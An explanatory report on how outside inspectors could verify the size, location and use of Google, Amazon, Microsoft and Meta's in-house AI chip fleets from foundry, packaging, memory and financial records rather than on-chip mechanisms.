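# Independent audits of hyperscalers' in-house AI chips without on-chip mechanisms

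## What an audit of an in-house chip fleet has to establish

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs the matrix arithmetic of neural networks far faster than a general-purpose processor, and with less electricity. Most of the world's AI computing power comes from accelerators that Nvidia designs and sells to others. The largest data-centre companies, or hyperscalers, also design accelerators for their own use. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each have at least one family of these in-house chips. Each company installs most of its chips in buildings it owns or leases.

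In an independent audit of an in-house chip fleet, the company (the operator) would declare how many chips it has, where they are and what they run, and an outside inspector would check the declaration. Interest in such audits comes largely from work on AI regulation and treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development unless they can check that rivals keep to the same limits. Chips could provide some of the evidence by reporting on themselves. Without such reports, inspectors have to rely on evidence from outside the chip, such as factory records, invoices, electricity use, site visits and measurements on cables.

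### The chip families and their size

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the oldest in-house chip family. Google started developing it with the chip firm Broadcom more than a decade ago. Amazon has Trainium and Inferentia, Microsoft has Maia, and Meta has MTIA. Their supply chains overlap heavily. According to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)*, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes the chips for all four companies, and Broadcom and its competitor Marvell together have roughly 95% of the market for co-designing custom accelerators.

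| Family | Operator | Outside design partners | Public figures on scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Google | Broadcom, MediaTek | About 2 million chips delivered a year in 2024 and 2025 |
| Trainium, Inferentia | Amazon, through its Annapurna Labs | Marvell (Trainium) | More than 1 million Trainium chips in service by December 2025 |
| MTIA | Meta | Broadcom | "Hundreds of thousands", for Facebook and Instagram |
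| Maia | Microsoft | Marvell | No total; Maia 200 entered service in January 2026 |

The TPU figure in the table is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware. The Trainium figure comes from Amazon, and the rest come from Tom's Hardware.

Raw chip counts are hard to compare across generations, so researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Each seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, and that almost 4 million of those are in TPUs. At the end of 2025, five hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle) held 71% of the computing power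 that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

The 71% describes who owns AI computing capacity across chips of every make, not just in-house ones. Every hyperscaler except Google still gets most of its capacity from Nvidia. Epoch AI leaves Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia out of the dataset, and notes that the two companies produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

These numbers rest mainly on suppliers' revenue and analysts' reports, and Epoch AI gives its TPU estimate an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That range of 1.4 million equals about 600,000 seventh-generation TPUs, which would draw about a gigawatt by Epoch AI's conversion. The best public estimate of Google's fleet is therefore uncertain by enough chips to fill a gigawatt campus. Baker and colleagues set the threshold for "large-scale" use at thousands of chips running for several months, which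 is on the order of a hundred times fewer chips. To detect use on that scale, an inspector needs records that the public does not have.

### What a sale would have recorded

When Nvidia sells accelerators to a cloud company, two firms with different interests each keep a record of the deal. If the chips cross a border, there may also be customs papers or an export licence. Nvidia also has reasons to know its customers. It has to comply with export controls, and it regularly tells investors how much of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies.

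Outsiders could identify an alleged chip shortfall at Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, only because records like these showed how many chips it had ordered. The allegation, as Epoch AI summarises it, is that Megaspeed's data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had ordered from Nvidia, and that the missing chips may have gone to China.

An in-house chip leaves one commercial trace, the supplier's invoice. Broadcom, for example, delivers TPUs to Google and books the revenue. After delivery, there is no record from an independent party. The same company is the chip's designer, owner and often its user, and if it moves ten thousand chips from one of its data halls to another in the same country, its own logs may be the only records that change. Epoch AI's method shows how little evidence there is. For Nvidia chips, it compares vendor disclosures with analysts'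 estimates and the buyers' capital spending. But it assigned every TPU made through 2025 to Google, and every Trainium and Inferentia chip to Amazon, because it had no reports of completed sales to anyone else.

Sale records also have large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, apparently mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. In 2026 US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of shipping at least $500 million worth of Nvidia servers there. An in-house fleet has fewer middlemen who could divert chips, so the concern is more about the owner.

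The premise that the chips never leave the company has started to fail for Google. Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, announced that Google would begin delivering TPUs to a select group of customers for use in their own data centres, and the first deliveries took place in the second quarter of 2026. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported that Alphabet's finance chief named no customers, that the company had booked only a small amount of revenue from the sales, and that Google was keeping most of its TPUs for itself or for rental through its cloud. Three months later the company described sales of TPU systems as "a meaningful contributor" to its cloud growth, according to Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. On the same call Google's cloud chief mentioned more than 100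 significant TPU customers, but he said that they start on Google's cloud, so the figure is not a count of hardware buyers.

Some TPU buyers are very large. TPUs now run production AI services at Meta, as Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported in October 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of seventh-generation TPUs through Broadcom, and Epoch AI estimated in April that these could take 10% to 20% of the year's TPU output. Bloomberg Intelligence forecasts that TPU sales, including related hardware and software, will grow from about $12 billion in 2026 to more than $135 billion by 2028, according to the Straits Times' *Google escalates Nvidia rivalry with specialised versions of AI chips* (2026). Because the market has severe supply shortages, the forecast is more reliable about sales growing than about how much they will grow.

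These TPU sales both help and hinder an inspector. Each sale adds a buyer whose records the inspector can check against Google's. But TPU production no longer equals Google's fleet, so the inspector has to subtract the chips that went elsewhere. Google could also falsely claim to have sold chips that are actually in an undeclared hall, so the audit has to include the supposed buyer's records. The other chip families still seem to stay mostly in-house. Epoch AI knew of no direct sales of Trainium as of April 2026, and Tom's Hardware mentions no sales of Maia or MTIA hardware. Meta uses MTIA for Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft runs Maia 200 in its own data centre for OpenAI's models and its Copilot assistant.

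### Three questions, and two ways for the answers to be wrong

The number of chips in a fleet depends on the date and on what counts as having a chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation, assuming a chip takes three months to get from sale to service. On those figures, a fifth of the total sold was legitimately in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. A declaration therefore has to give a cut-off date and list chips in warehouses, under repair and scrapped as well as those in racks. It also has to count chips by model, because a total in H100-equivalents could stay the same while an operator swapped many old chips for fewer new ones.

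An audit must also establish where the chips are, which public research has barely covered. Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't include location, and its separate tracker of large data centres covers only a minority of the world's stock. Ownership doesn't reliably show whose building a chip is in, because hyperscalers lease halls, share facilities with outside investors through joint ventures, and now place TPUs with customers. Each entry in a declaration therefore needs an address and the name of whoever controls the building.

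An audit also has to establish who uses the chips and for what. Amazon had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running at its Project Rainier site in Indiana by October 2025, and Anthropic was using them. Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of the total. An inspector could count and locate every TPU correctly and still not know whether the chips in a given hall had been used to train a new model or to rank advertisements.

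A declaration can be wrong because it lists chips that are not there or because it leaves out chips that exist. Megaspeed's accounts would allegedly have made the first error if they had matched its orders. Financial auditors call the corresponding tests existence and completeness. To test existence, the inspector picks entries from the declaration and goes to look for the chips. To test completeness, the inspector has to start from evidence the operator did not supply, such as the foundry's shipping records or a power line to an unlisted building, and check whether the declaration accounts for it.

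Suppose that an operator declares 100,000 chips but owns 110,000. An inspector draws 500 serial numbers at random from the declaration, visits the sites and finds all 500 chips in their racks. This is good evidence that the 100,000 declared chips are real, but it is no evidence about the other 10,000, because they had no chance of being drawn. A sample of 5,000 would have the same problem. An operator who secretly moves chips from a declared hall to an undeclared one makes the declaration wrong in two ways, because it lists chips that are no longer in the first hall and omits those in the second.

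Baker and colleagues divide the problem similarly. They separate checking the declared uses of computing from establishing that there are no undeclared ones. They split the second task into accounting for all activity in known data centres and ruling out hidden data centres. Hidden data centres are the hardest case for any method that begins with a visit, because inspectors don't know where to go.

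### Where the chip's own reports begin

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into the accelerator that reports on its identity, location or use, or restricts them. The best-known form is attestation, in which the chip issues a cryptographically signed statement about what it is or which software it is running. An audit without on-chip mechanisms uses none of these functions. It also excludes activity figures from the chip's internal counters, because they come from circuits and firmware that someone designed to produce them. The audit relies instead on what an inspector can see or measure from outside. The inspector may read a serial number, put a meter, possibly their own, on the power feed of a rack, or tap a network cable between machines. A serial number is allowed even if the factory fused it into the silicon, because it is an inert mark, like the number on an engine block.

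Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip verification, and the supplier of in-house accelerators is the company under audit. The situation may change somewhat for new chips, though not for the millions already installed. Google has announced the 8tx, a TPU for confidential computing, for 2027, and Baker and colleagues list confidential computing among the chip features that could support verification.

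A RAND working paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance on its own. Only one is on-chip. Two use external devices (network taps, and analogue sensors such as power meters), and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. An inspector could therefore use five of the six without on-chip mechanisms. But according to the paper, operators will probably be able to get around the external devices until there has been substantial further research, and the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The paper includes satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Its analysis is based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, so its estimates of what could work still need to be tested in field trials.

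### A regulator at home and an inspector abroad

Who conducts the audit matters as much as what they may measure. A domestic regulator auditing a broadly cooperative firm is mostly looking for bad record-keeping, or at worst for a deception that the firm has to carry out alone, because the electricity supplier, the landlord and the customs office would risk penalties by joining in. A foreign inspector checking compliance with a treaty may face a state that wants the chips hidden and can order all three to help. Baker and colleagues judge their proposals by this harder standard, which is whether a method works against states determined to conceal a violation.

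A single document is much weaker evidence when the state can help a firm cheat, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a site holds undeclared chips, and then receives an electricity bill that matches the declaration. An honest operator would produce a matching bill 95% of the time. If a cheating firm acting alone might manage it 10% of the time, the bill lowers the inspector's estimate to about 1%. If the state can pressure the utility, a cheating firm might manage it 80% of the time, and the same bill lowers the estimate only to between 8% and 9%.

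Not all evidence loses value in this way. Satellites can photograph a building without anyone's permission, so a hostile state can camouflage the building but cannot withhold the picture. Refusal to cooperate can also be evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation it can count as a sign of a violation. The value of factory records depends on where the factory is. TSMC is a Taiwanese company, so its records would keep much of their value for an inspector who suspected Washington of helping to hide part of an American fleet, provided that Taiwan allowed access to them. But when the Chinese foundry SMIC makes chips for Huawei, there are no foundry records outside China.

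## Counting chips from foundry, packaging and memory records

Every TPU and Trainium chip starts on a silicon wafer in a factory that neither Google nor Amazon owns. Several other companies handle the chip before it reaches a data centre, and each keeps records for its own purposes, such as billing customers and tracing defects. Because the operator does not write these records, an inspector can use them to check whether the operator's declaration of its chips is complete.

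### From wafer to delivered accelerator

According to Epoch AI, Google designs the TPU's high-level architecture, while Broadcom does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders with TSMC. An inspector who searched TSMC's order book for Google might therefore find very few TPUs. Counting all of Broadcom's orders would give too high a total, because Broadcom has six major customers for its custom accelerators, including Meta and OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon does more of the work itself but still uses two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip. So the design partners have to show which orders they placed for which customer.

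TSMC starts production with a batch of blank wafers, called a lot, and has to know how many wafers it started for each design. Over several months its machines build dozens of copies of the same circuit, called dies, on every wafer. Before a saw cuts the wafer apart, a test machine probes every die to find out which ones work. The machine normally also writes an identification number into each die then, according to *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability* in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. The test produces a map of good and bad dies, which gives the yield, the share of dies that work. TSMC or an outside test firm holds this map, and the design partner probably has a copy.

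The good dies then go to advanced packaging, where TSMC's CoWoS process joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The seventh-generation TPU has two compute dies and 192 gigabytes of HBM, and Amazon's Trainium3 has 144 gigabytes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists only three HBM makers: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Each knows how many stacks it shipped and to whom.

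Packaging plants track individual units. A manager at the packaging company Amkor told Semiconductor Engineering that a camera scans a code on each package's base layer at every stage, and that the plant records the process and equipment used. The plant then marks the finished package with a barcode linked to that history.

In the last factory step, an assembler mounts the package and its power supply on a circuit board and tests the module. It can count the packages it received, the boards it shipped and the units that failed. Broadcom then delivers the TPUs to Google and sends an invoice. Each time chips pass from one company to another, both the sender and the receiver have a reason to record the number, so falsifying it requires changing both companies' records.

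### The wafer count and its main unknown

An inspector can estimate the number of accelerators from the number of wafers:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ compute dies per accelerator

Suppose that TSMC processes 10,000 wafers, each 300 mm across, for a chip with dies of 800 mm². A wafer's area is about 70,700 mm², or 88 times the area of a die, but some of it is wasted at the edge because the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round. A standard approximation for this loss, π × wafer diameter ÷ √(2 × die area), gives about 24 dies, which leaves about 64 per wafer and 640,000 in total. If the yield is 60%, 384,000 of these dies work, and if it is 70%, 448,000 do. An inspector who knows only that the yield is in this range therefore has an uncertainty of 64,000 good dies.

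With two compute dies per accelerator, as in the seventh-generation TPU, the range becomes 192,000 to 224,000 accelerators. The difference of 32,000 is several times larger than the fleet of a few thousand chips that Baker and colleagues want inspectors to be able to detect.

Yield is hard to estimate from outside the factory because a small change in defect density has a large effect on it. In the simplest model of chip manufacturing, defects fall on the wafer at random, and the yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the die area and D is the average number of defects per unit area. For an 800 mm² die, a yield of 60% means 0.064 defects per square centimetre, and 70% means 0.045. So a factory that removed about two defects from every 100 square centimetres would raise its yield from 60% to 70% and get 64,000 more good dies from the same wafers. The yield also depends on the customer, who may accept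 a die with a faulty part if the design includes spare circuits.

Public figures on packaging leave a similar gap. Tom's Hardware puts Broadcom's share of CoWoS capacity at about 15%, or roughly 150,000 wafers. Each wafer holds the bases of whole packages, so the number that fit depends on package size. Broadcom's share is enough for 3 million accelerators if a wafer has room for 20 large packages, or 5.25 million if it has room for 35 smaller ones. Broadcom's customers would share either total.

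Even so, packaging data has produced at least one good public estimate. In February 2025 the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024. Together the two figures imply roughly 1.4 million chips over the two years. In February 2026 Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch AI's first estimate, which relied mostly on evidence from data centres, had been 2.5 million.

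One match does not show that the method is reliable. Amazon's word "landed" could mean delivered or in operation, and estimates for its older chips differ widely. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that TSMC made about 200,000 older Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, while figures from Omdia, another research firm, imply about a million.

### Checking the count against packages and memory

An inspector with access to packaging and memory records can estimate the number of chips much more accurately than outside analysts can. Suppose that in the example above the memory makers delivered 1.64 million HBM stacks for the chip, and that each accelerator needs eight. Then there cannot be more than 205,000 accelerators, whatever the yield was. Suppose also that the packaging plant's log records 202,000 packages started, and that 97% to 99% of packages pass the final test.

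| Records available to the inspector | Possible number of accelerators | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers only | 192,000 to 224,000 | 32,000 |
| Wafers and memory deliveries | 192,000 to 205,000 | 13,000 |
| Wafers, memory deliveries and packaging log | 196,000 to 200,000 | 4,000 |

The packaging plant also has an exact count of the packages that passed, so it could give the inspector a total to check against the wafer and memory figures. If the plant claimed to have finished only 180,000 accelerators, 200,000 of the memory stacks would be unaccounted for. They might be in a warehouse, where the inspector could count them, or in 25,000 unreported accelerators. To hide those accelerators, the packager and a memory maker would have to falsify their records by matching amounts, probably in two different countries.

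HBM is a standard product, and a stack that suits a TPU may also suit an Nvidia chip. To check chip counts against memory, the inspector therefore needs delivery records from all three makers, broken down by customer, and a count of unused stacks. This check may still miss some accelerators. Tom's Hardware reports CoWoS packaging for Meta's MTIA chips from the 300 series onwards, and many of the MTIA chips already in service may be older. The inspector would have to count those from wafer records and whatever records the ordinary packaging plants kept.

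### Scrap, rework and stored dies

A dishonest factory could hide chips by reporting a lower yield than it achieved. At a reported yield of 60%, the factory in the example would list 256,000 dies as scrap. If the true yield were 70%, a quarter of those dies would work. An inspector could check for this by testing dies from the scrap. A random sample of 20 would then include at least one working die more than 99% of the time. If only one in a hundred worked, the inspector would need to test about 300 for a 95% chance of finding one. If somebody had removed the working dies, the scrap would contain fewer dies than the factory listed.

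These tests work only if the factory keeps its scrap. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose counting broken or surplus finished AI chips as working until the treaty's technical body certifies their destruction. A factory could apply the same rule to failed dies, although it would have to store hundreds of thousands of them and might worry about rivals studying them.

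The chief executive of DR Yield, which makes yield-analysis software, told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer can leave its lot for extra processing or rework. An inspector who counts by lot might then miss the wafer or count it twice, even if no one is cheating. Counting by the laser-marked code on each wafer avoids this problem.

Good dies can also wait in storage before packaging. The number packaged in a period is the stock at the start, plus the good dies produced, minus the stock at the end and any losses. If a design partner had 40,000 unreported dies in storage, it could turn them into 20,000 TPUs as soon as it obtained memory and packaging capacity. The stock reports of every company in the chain, like the operator's declaration, need a common cut-off date.

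### The number fused into each die

To check whether a particular chip in a data hall is one that the factory recorded, the inspector needs an identifier that appears both in the factory's records and on the chip, because totals don't identify individual chips. Most digital chips already have such an identifier, the electronic chip identifier (ECID).

An ECID usually consists of the lot number, the wafer number and the die's horizontal and vertical position on the wafer. This combination is unique because two dies cannot come from the same position on the same wafer. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number with these fields that the company programs into each device during its initial test. Electronic Products & Technology (2017) describes another design that also records the vendor, the factory, the speed grade and whether the die passed its test.

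The test machine writes the number into tiny fuses. It records a one by sending enough current through a fuse to change it permanently, and a zero by leaving the fuse alone. *A Look at Metal eFuses* (Gibb, 2015) examines fuses of this kind in chips from Intel and TSMC. An inspector can later read the number without opening the package, through the chip's test port, often called JTAG, which has four or five pins on the circuit board. Semiconductor Engineering's *Plugging Gaps in the IC Supply Chain* explains that the circuits holding an identifier can be read only when the chip has power.

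A forger can blow more fuses but cannot restore them. The number 0110 could become 0111, for example, but never 0101. The new number might belong to another real die, but then two chips would share it. To write an arbitrary number, a forger would have to remove the package, rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam and reassemble the chip. Naci Cankaya argues in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that this would be very difficult on a large scale and that a laboratory could find traces of the work. The design in Electronic Products & Technology can also include a checksum of the identifier, which would no longer match if even one bit changed.

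Reading the number is the weaker point, because the same design lets the chip's designer block parts of the fuse memory from being read through the test port. An operator that designs its own chips could probably also build a port that returns a false number. An inspector could guard against this by opening a few randomly chosen chips and examining the fuses under a microscope, although this would destroy the chips.

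ECIDs may also become less common. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the fuse memory that stores them is becoming unreliable in the most advanced manufacturing processes, and that designers are moving to circuits that derive an identity from random variations in the silicon. Such a circuit computes the identity each time it is needed, so it is closer to an on-chip mechanism than to a serial number.

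### A public fingerprint of TSMC's records

Factory records are only useful if nobody has tampered with them. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing secrets about the company's most advanced process. Cankaya argues that insiders who can copy secrets might also be able to alter production databases, for example to erase chips that smugglers had diverted. He proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its list of chip identifiers now. This short code would reveal any later change to the list.

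The method uses a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short number. A small change in the data changes the number completely, and in practice nobody can find two pieces of data that produce the same one. TSMC would first hash the record of each chip. It would then pair up the results, hash each pair, and repeat until one number remained. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the final number is its root. A list of 448,000 dies takes 19 rounds of pairing, because 2¹⁹ is about 524,000. TSMC would publish only the root, and a new one whenever it added a batch.

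If a die were disputed, TSMC could show the inspector that die's record and 19 intermediate hashes. The inspector could recompute the root from these and compare it with the published one, without seeing any other record. TSMC should also add a secret random value to each record before hashing it. Otherwise, because lot numbers and wafer positions are easy to guess, an outsider who obtained some of the intermediate hashes could use them to check guesses. Web browsers already depend on logs built with the same kind of tree to check security certificates, and Cankaya notes that these logs have recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

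The published root would prove that a certain list existed on a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, but it would not show how many chips are on the list. To count them, an inspector would need TSMC to share the full list. Even then, an entry would show only that TSMC recorded a die, and the inspector would need packaging records to find out whether the die became part of a working accelerator. The list also would not show where the chip went. Cankaya calls this the harder question and points to a scheme by Zhang and Guin (2019), in which each company in the supply chain signs the identifier when it hands the chip over.

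Despite the title of his article, Cankaya only infers that TSMC has such a list. He writes that it does "in all likelihood", because the ECID standard is more than ten years old and factories need chip identifiers to trace faults. TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management* supports much of this. It describes tracing each die to its position on the original wafer, and a barcode for every package that leads to a searchable history of materials, machines and test results.

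However, TSMC does not mention ECIDs there or say how long it keeps the data. The description also concerns packages that TSMC assembles itself, and records may be less complete for dies that go to another packager. The omission of ECIDs is probably a small problem. If an ECID contains the lot, wafer and position, TSMC could match it to its own die map even if Broadcom had chosen the format. So Cankaya is probably right about the TPUs and Trainium chips that TSMC packages today. For chips from several years ago, that depends on how long TSMC keeps its records.

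A commitment also cannot correct a list that was false from the start. Cankaya considers this risk far-fetched, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to pressure TSMC without any employee speaking out. This argument is convincing for past chips but much weaker for future production, because once an agreement limits AI chips, a government or company that wants to cheat has a clear reason to keep a few lots off the list.

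### Inspectors in the factories

Inspectors have to watch production itself to catch lots that never entered the records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a hypothetical system based on nuclear safeguards. Factories would submit regular accounts of the chips they make, and inspectors would install instruments on the production line and continuously monitor the gates where chips leave. Inspectors would also check that the plant's layout matches its declared design and look for signs of tampering and diversion.

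Later proposals give factory inspectors similar tasks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would have them establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind, and possibly take samples midway through production. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds checks that a plant stays below a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. Samples would matter in an audit of TPUs because wafers of accelerators and wafers of phone processors are hard to tell apart once they are sealed in boxes for shipping.

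Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate chip factory inspections, including cameras, employee interviews and stock audits, as highly feasible within a year. They note that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and they expect tracking chips from the factory to work better than searching for secret data centres. But they assume strong political support, and nobody has yet tried to run a chip factory under this kind of supervision.

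TSMC and its customers would have good reasons to object, because TSMC keeps its yields secret and a competitor could learn a great deal about Google's plans from the number of wafers Broadcom orders. TSMC could report only the number of good dies for each chip. This would protect the most sensitive figures, but without the wafer count and yield, the inspector could no longer use the formula to check whether the number was plausible. It would be better to let an inspector see all the figures inside the plant and take out only the totals.

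Another difficulty is that Taiwan probably could not sign a treaty on AI chips, because most governments do not formally recognise it as a state. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities, under an agreement between Taiwan, the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC. However, Taiwan would have much more to lose from a leak of information about chip production, which is its most important industry, than from one about its few nuclear facilities.

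### Other suppliers and older chips

A count based on TSMC's records misses any chip that another company makes. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. A hyperscaler is more likely to sign an ordinary contract with a second supplier, which it could do openly. Tesla, for example, has signed a $16.5 billion deal with Samsung to manufacture its AI6 chip. Relying on one design partner's records can leave a similar gap, because Broadcom's records will not include any orders that MediaTek, Google's other design partner, places with TSMC itself.

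Memory records would help here, since a TPU from Samsung's factory would still need HBM from one of the same three companies. The inspector would see stacks going to an unfamiliar packaging plant and could ask what they were for. Samsung would be a difficult case because it makes both processors and HBM. It could supply the memory for an undeclared accelerator itself, so no outside company would have a record of the delivery. Koopmanschap and Barten find no alternative to TSMC's advanced packaging at a comparable scale or yield, but hiding 20,000 accelerators would require packaging capacity equal to only a small fraction of TSMC's.

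Existing chips are harder to count than new ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, nobody has centrally tracked the world's millions of AI chips. An inspector would have to use archived records to count the estimated 4 million TPUs that Google received in 2024 and 2025. TSMC has probably disposed of most of the scrap from those years, so nobody could verify the reported yields. A 5% error in the count would be 200,000 chips.

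Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors could track all new production, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when an agreement begins. Any chips they missed would matter less as the chips wore out or became obsolete. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, so some TPUs from 2025 could still be running in 2031.

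## Checking the count against contracts, invoices and published accounts

Somebody pays for every accelerator that leaves the factory, and the buyer, the seller and often a customs office or tax authority hold records of the purchase. Factory records show how many chips were made, while purchase records show who bought them and sometimes which building they went to. An inspector with legal access could read the number of units directly from the purchase records. Outsiders have to estimate it from published revenue, which is much less precise.

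### The papers to ask for

When Google orders TPUs from Broadcom, the purchase order lists the model, quantity, price and delivery date. Broadcom's invoice lists what it delivered, which may differ because buyers change their orders. The warehouse that receives the boards separately records how many arrive. Companies normally compare these three records before they pay. An inspector should get the invoices from Broadcom as well as from Google, because Google could leave some out.

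After delivery, the chips should appear in the operator's fixed-asset register, a list of the equipment it owns with the date, cost and usually the site of each item. The company needs this list to calculate depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over its expected life. A $12,000 TPU expected to last six years adds $2,000 a year in depreciation. Deleting 10,000 of them from the register would cut annual depreciation by $20 million, and the register would no longer match the invoices. A chip's book value falls to zero after six years even if it still works, so the inspector also needs the entries for fully depreciated equipment. If the register lists a whole rack as one asset, the inspector needs the rack's parts list too.

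| Record | Who else may hold a copy | Evidence of number | Evidence of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Design partner | Units ordered, before any changes | Delivery address, often a warehouse |
| Invoice and delivery note | Design partner, carrier | Units delivered, by model | Delivery address |
| Customs entry | Customs office, customs broker | Units or value per shipment | Port and importer |
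| Fixed-asset register | Financial auditor, in part | Chips or racks, with their cost | Usually the site |
| Disposal record | Recycler or buyer | Units scrapped or sold | Usually the last site |
| Insurance schedule | Insurer | Total value only | Value at each site |
| Tax-exemption filing | Tax authority | Cost of equipment, seldom units | The site that qualifies |

Customs entries are useful only for chips that cross a border, and their product codes cover many kinds of computer parts. The inspector would need the commercial invoice for each entry to tell a TPU board from an ordinary server board.

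Insurance and tax records are better evidence of where chips are than of how many there are. Insurers ask for equipment values by site to estimate how much a single fire could destroy, although very large companies may carry much of this risk themselves. Many US states waive sales tax on data-centre equipment, and may require operators claiming the exemption to report what they spent at the site. That figure sets an upper limit on the number of chips. For example, equipment worth $600 million cannot include more than 50,000 TPUs at $12,000 each. The true number would be lower because the total also covers servers, switches and cooling. Where a local government taxes the same equipment by value, the operator has a reason to report a low figure for that tax, so the inspector should compare the two filings.

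Contracts and invoices are usually kept longer than factory scrap. Tax and company law in most countries requires firms to keep accounting records for several years, so invoices for the TPUs from 2024 and 2025 should still exist.

### Estimating TPU numbers from Broadcom's revenue

Epoch AI estimates how many TPUs Google receives, starting from what Broadcom tells its investors. This is the best method available without access to invoices.

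Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue every quarter, but the figure includes networking chips. Its managers have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65% to 70% of the total. In the 2024 financial year the total was $12.2 billion, which puts custom accelerators at $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Broadcom's two main customers for them were Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Subtracting this leaves roughly $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

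Broadcom's total was about $20 billion in 2025, of which custom accelerators made up around $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's share in several ways. If Google's TPU spending grew at the same rate as its capital spending, which rose by roughly 75% in 2025, it reached $12 billion to $13 billion. A second estimate assumes that Google accounted for 90% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, or about $12 billion. Other analysts' figures range from $11 billion to $13 billion. A figure of $13 billion would leave nothing for Meta, which had spent nearly $1 billion the year before, so $12 billion is more plausible.

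The next step is to estimate the price of a chip, which neither company publishes. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the logic dies, the memory, the advanced packaging, and the circuit board with its power supply and testing. For the seventh-generation TPU, the sum is $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom then adds its profit. At a gross margin of 60%, production costs are 40% of the price, so a chip that costs $5,000 to make sells for $12,500. Epoch AI's median estimate of this TPU's price is $12,000.

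Broadcom's margin on custom chips is a guess based on remarks to investors. In early 2024 its chief executive, Hock Tan, suggested that custom chips could earn about the same margin as the rest of the company, then around 75%. In 2025 the company described the margin as lower than that, and the bank UBS put it at 55%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%. If a chip costs $5,000 to produce, its price is $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%. At those prices, $12 billion would buy 1.2 million chips or 840,000.

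### How price and product mix change the answer

Published prices for the seventh-generation TPU differ by even more. The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000, but a semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. $12 billion buys 1.0 million chips at $12,000 and 1.5 million at $8,000, so uncertainty about the price alone changes the estimated count by half a million.

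The higher price is more plausible. If the chip costs $5,000 to make, a price of $8,000 would leave Broadcom a margin of 37.5%. Tan has firmly rejected a suggestion that the margin on custom AI chips was as low as 45% to 50%. At a 60% margin, an $8,000 price would mean the chip cost only $3,200 to make, well below Epoch AI's range. Still, the same research firm's prices for three earlier TPUs closely match Epoch AI's, so its estimate deserves some weight.

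Google spent the $12 billion on several models. The seventh generation entered production only in the second half of 2025, and Epoch AI expected most of the increase to come in 2026. Google was also buying the v6e, a sixth-generation chip with a median price of $4,100, and the v5p, an older training chip at $6,000. If half the money went on the v6e and a quarter on each of the other two, Google would have received about 1.46 million v6e chips, 500,000 v5p chips and 250,000 of the seventh generation, or 2.2 million in total. Moving $1 billion from the newest chip to the v6e would raise the total by about 160,000.

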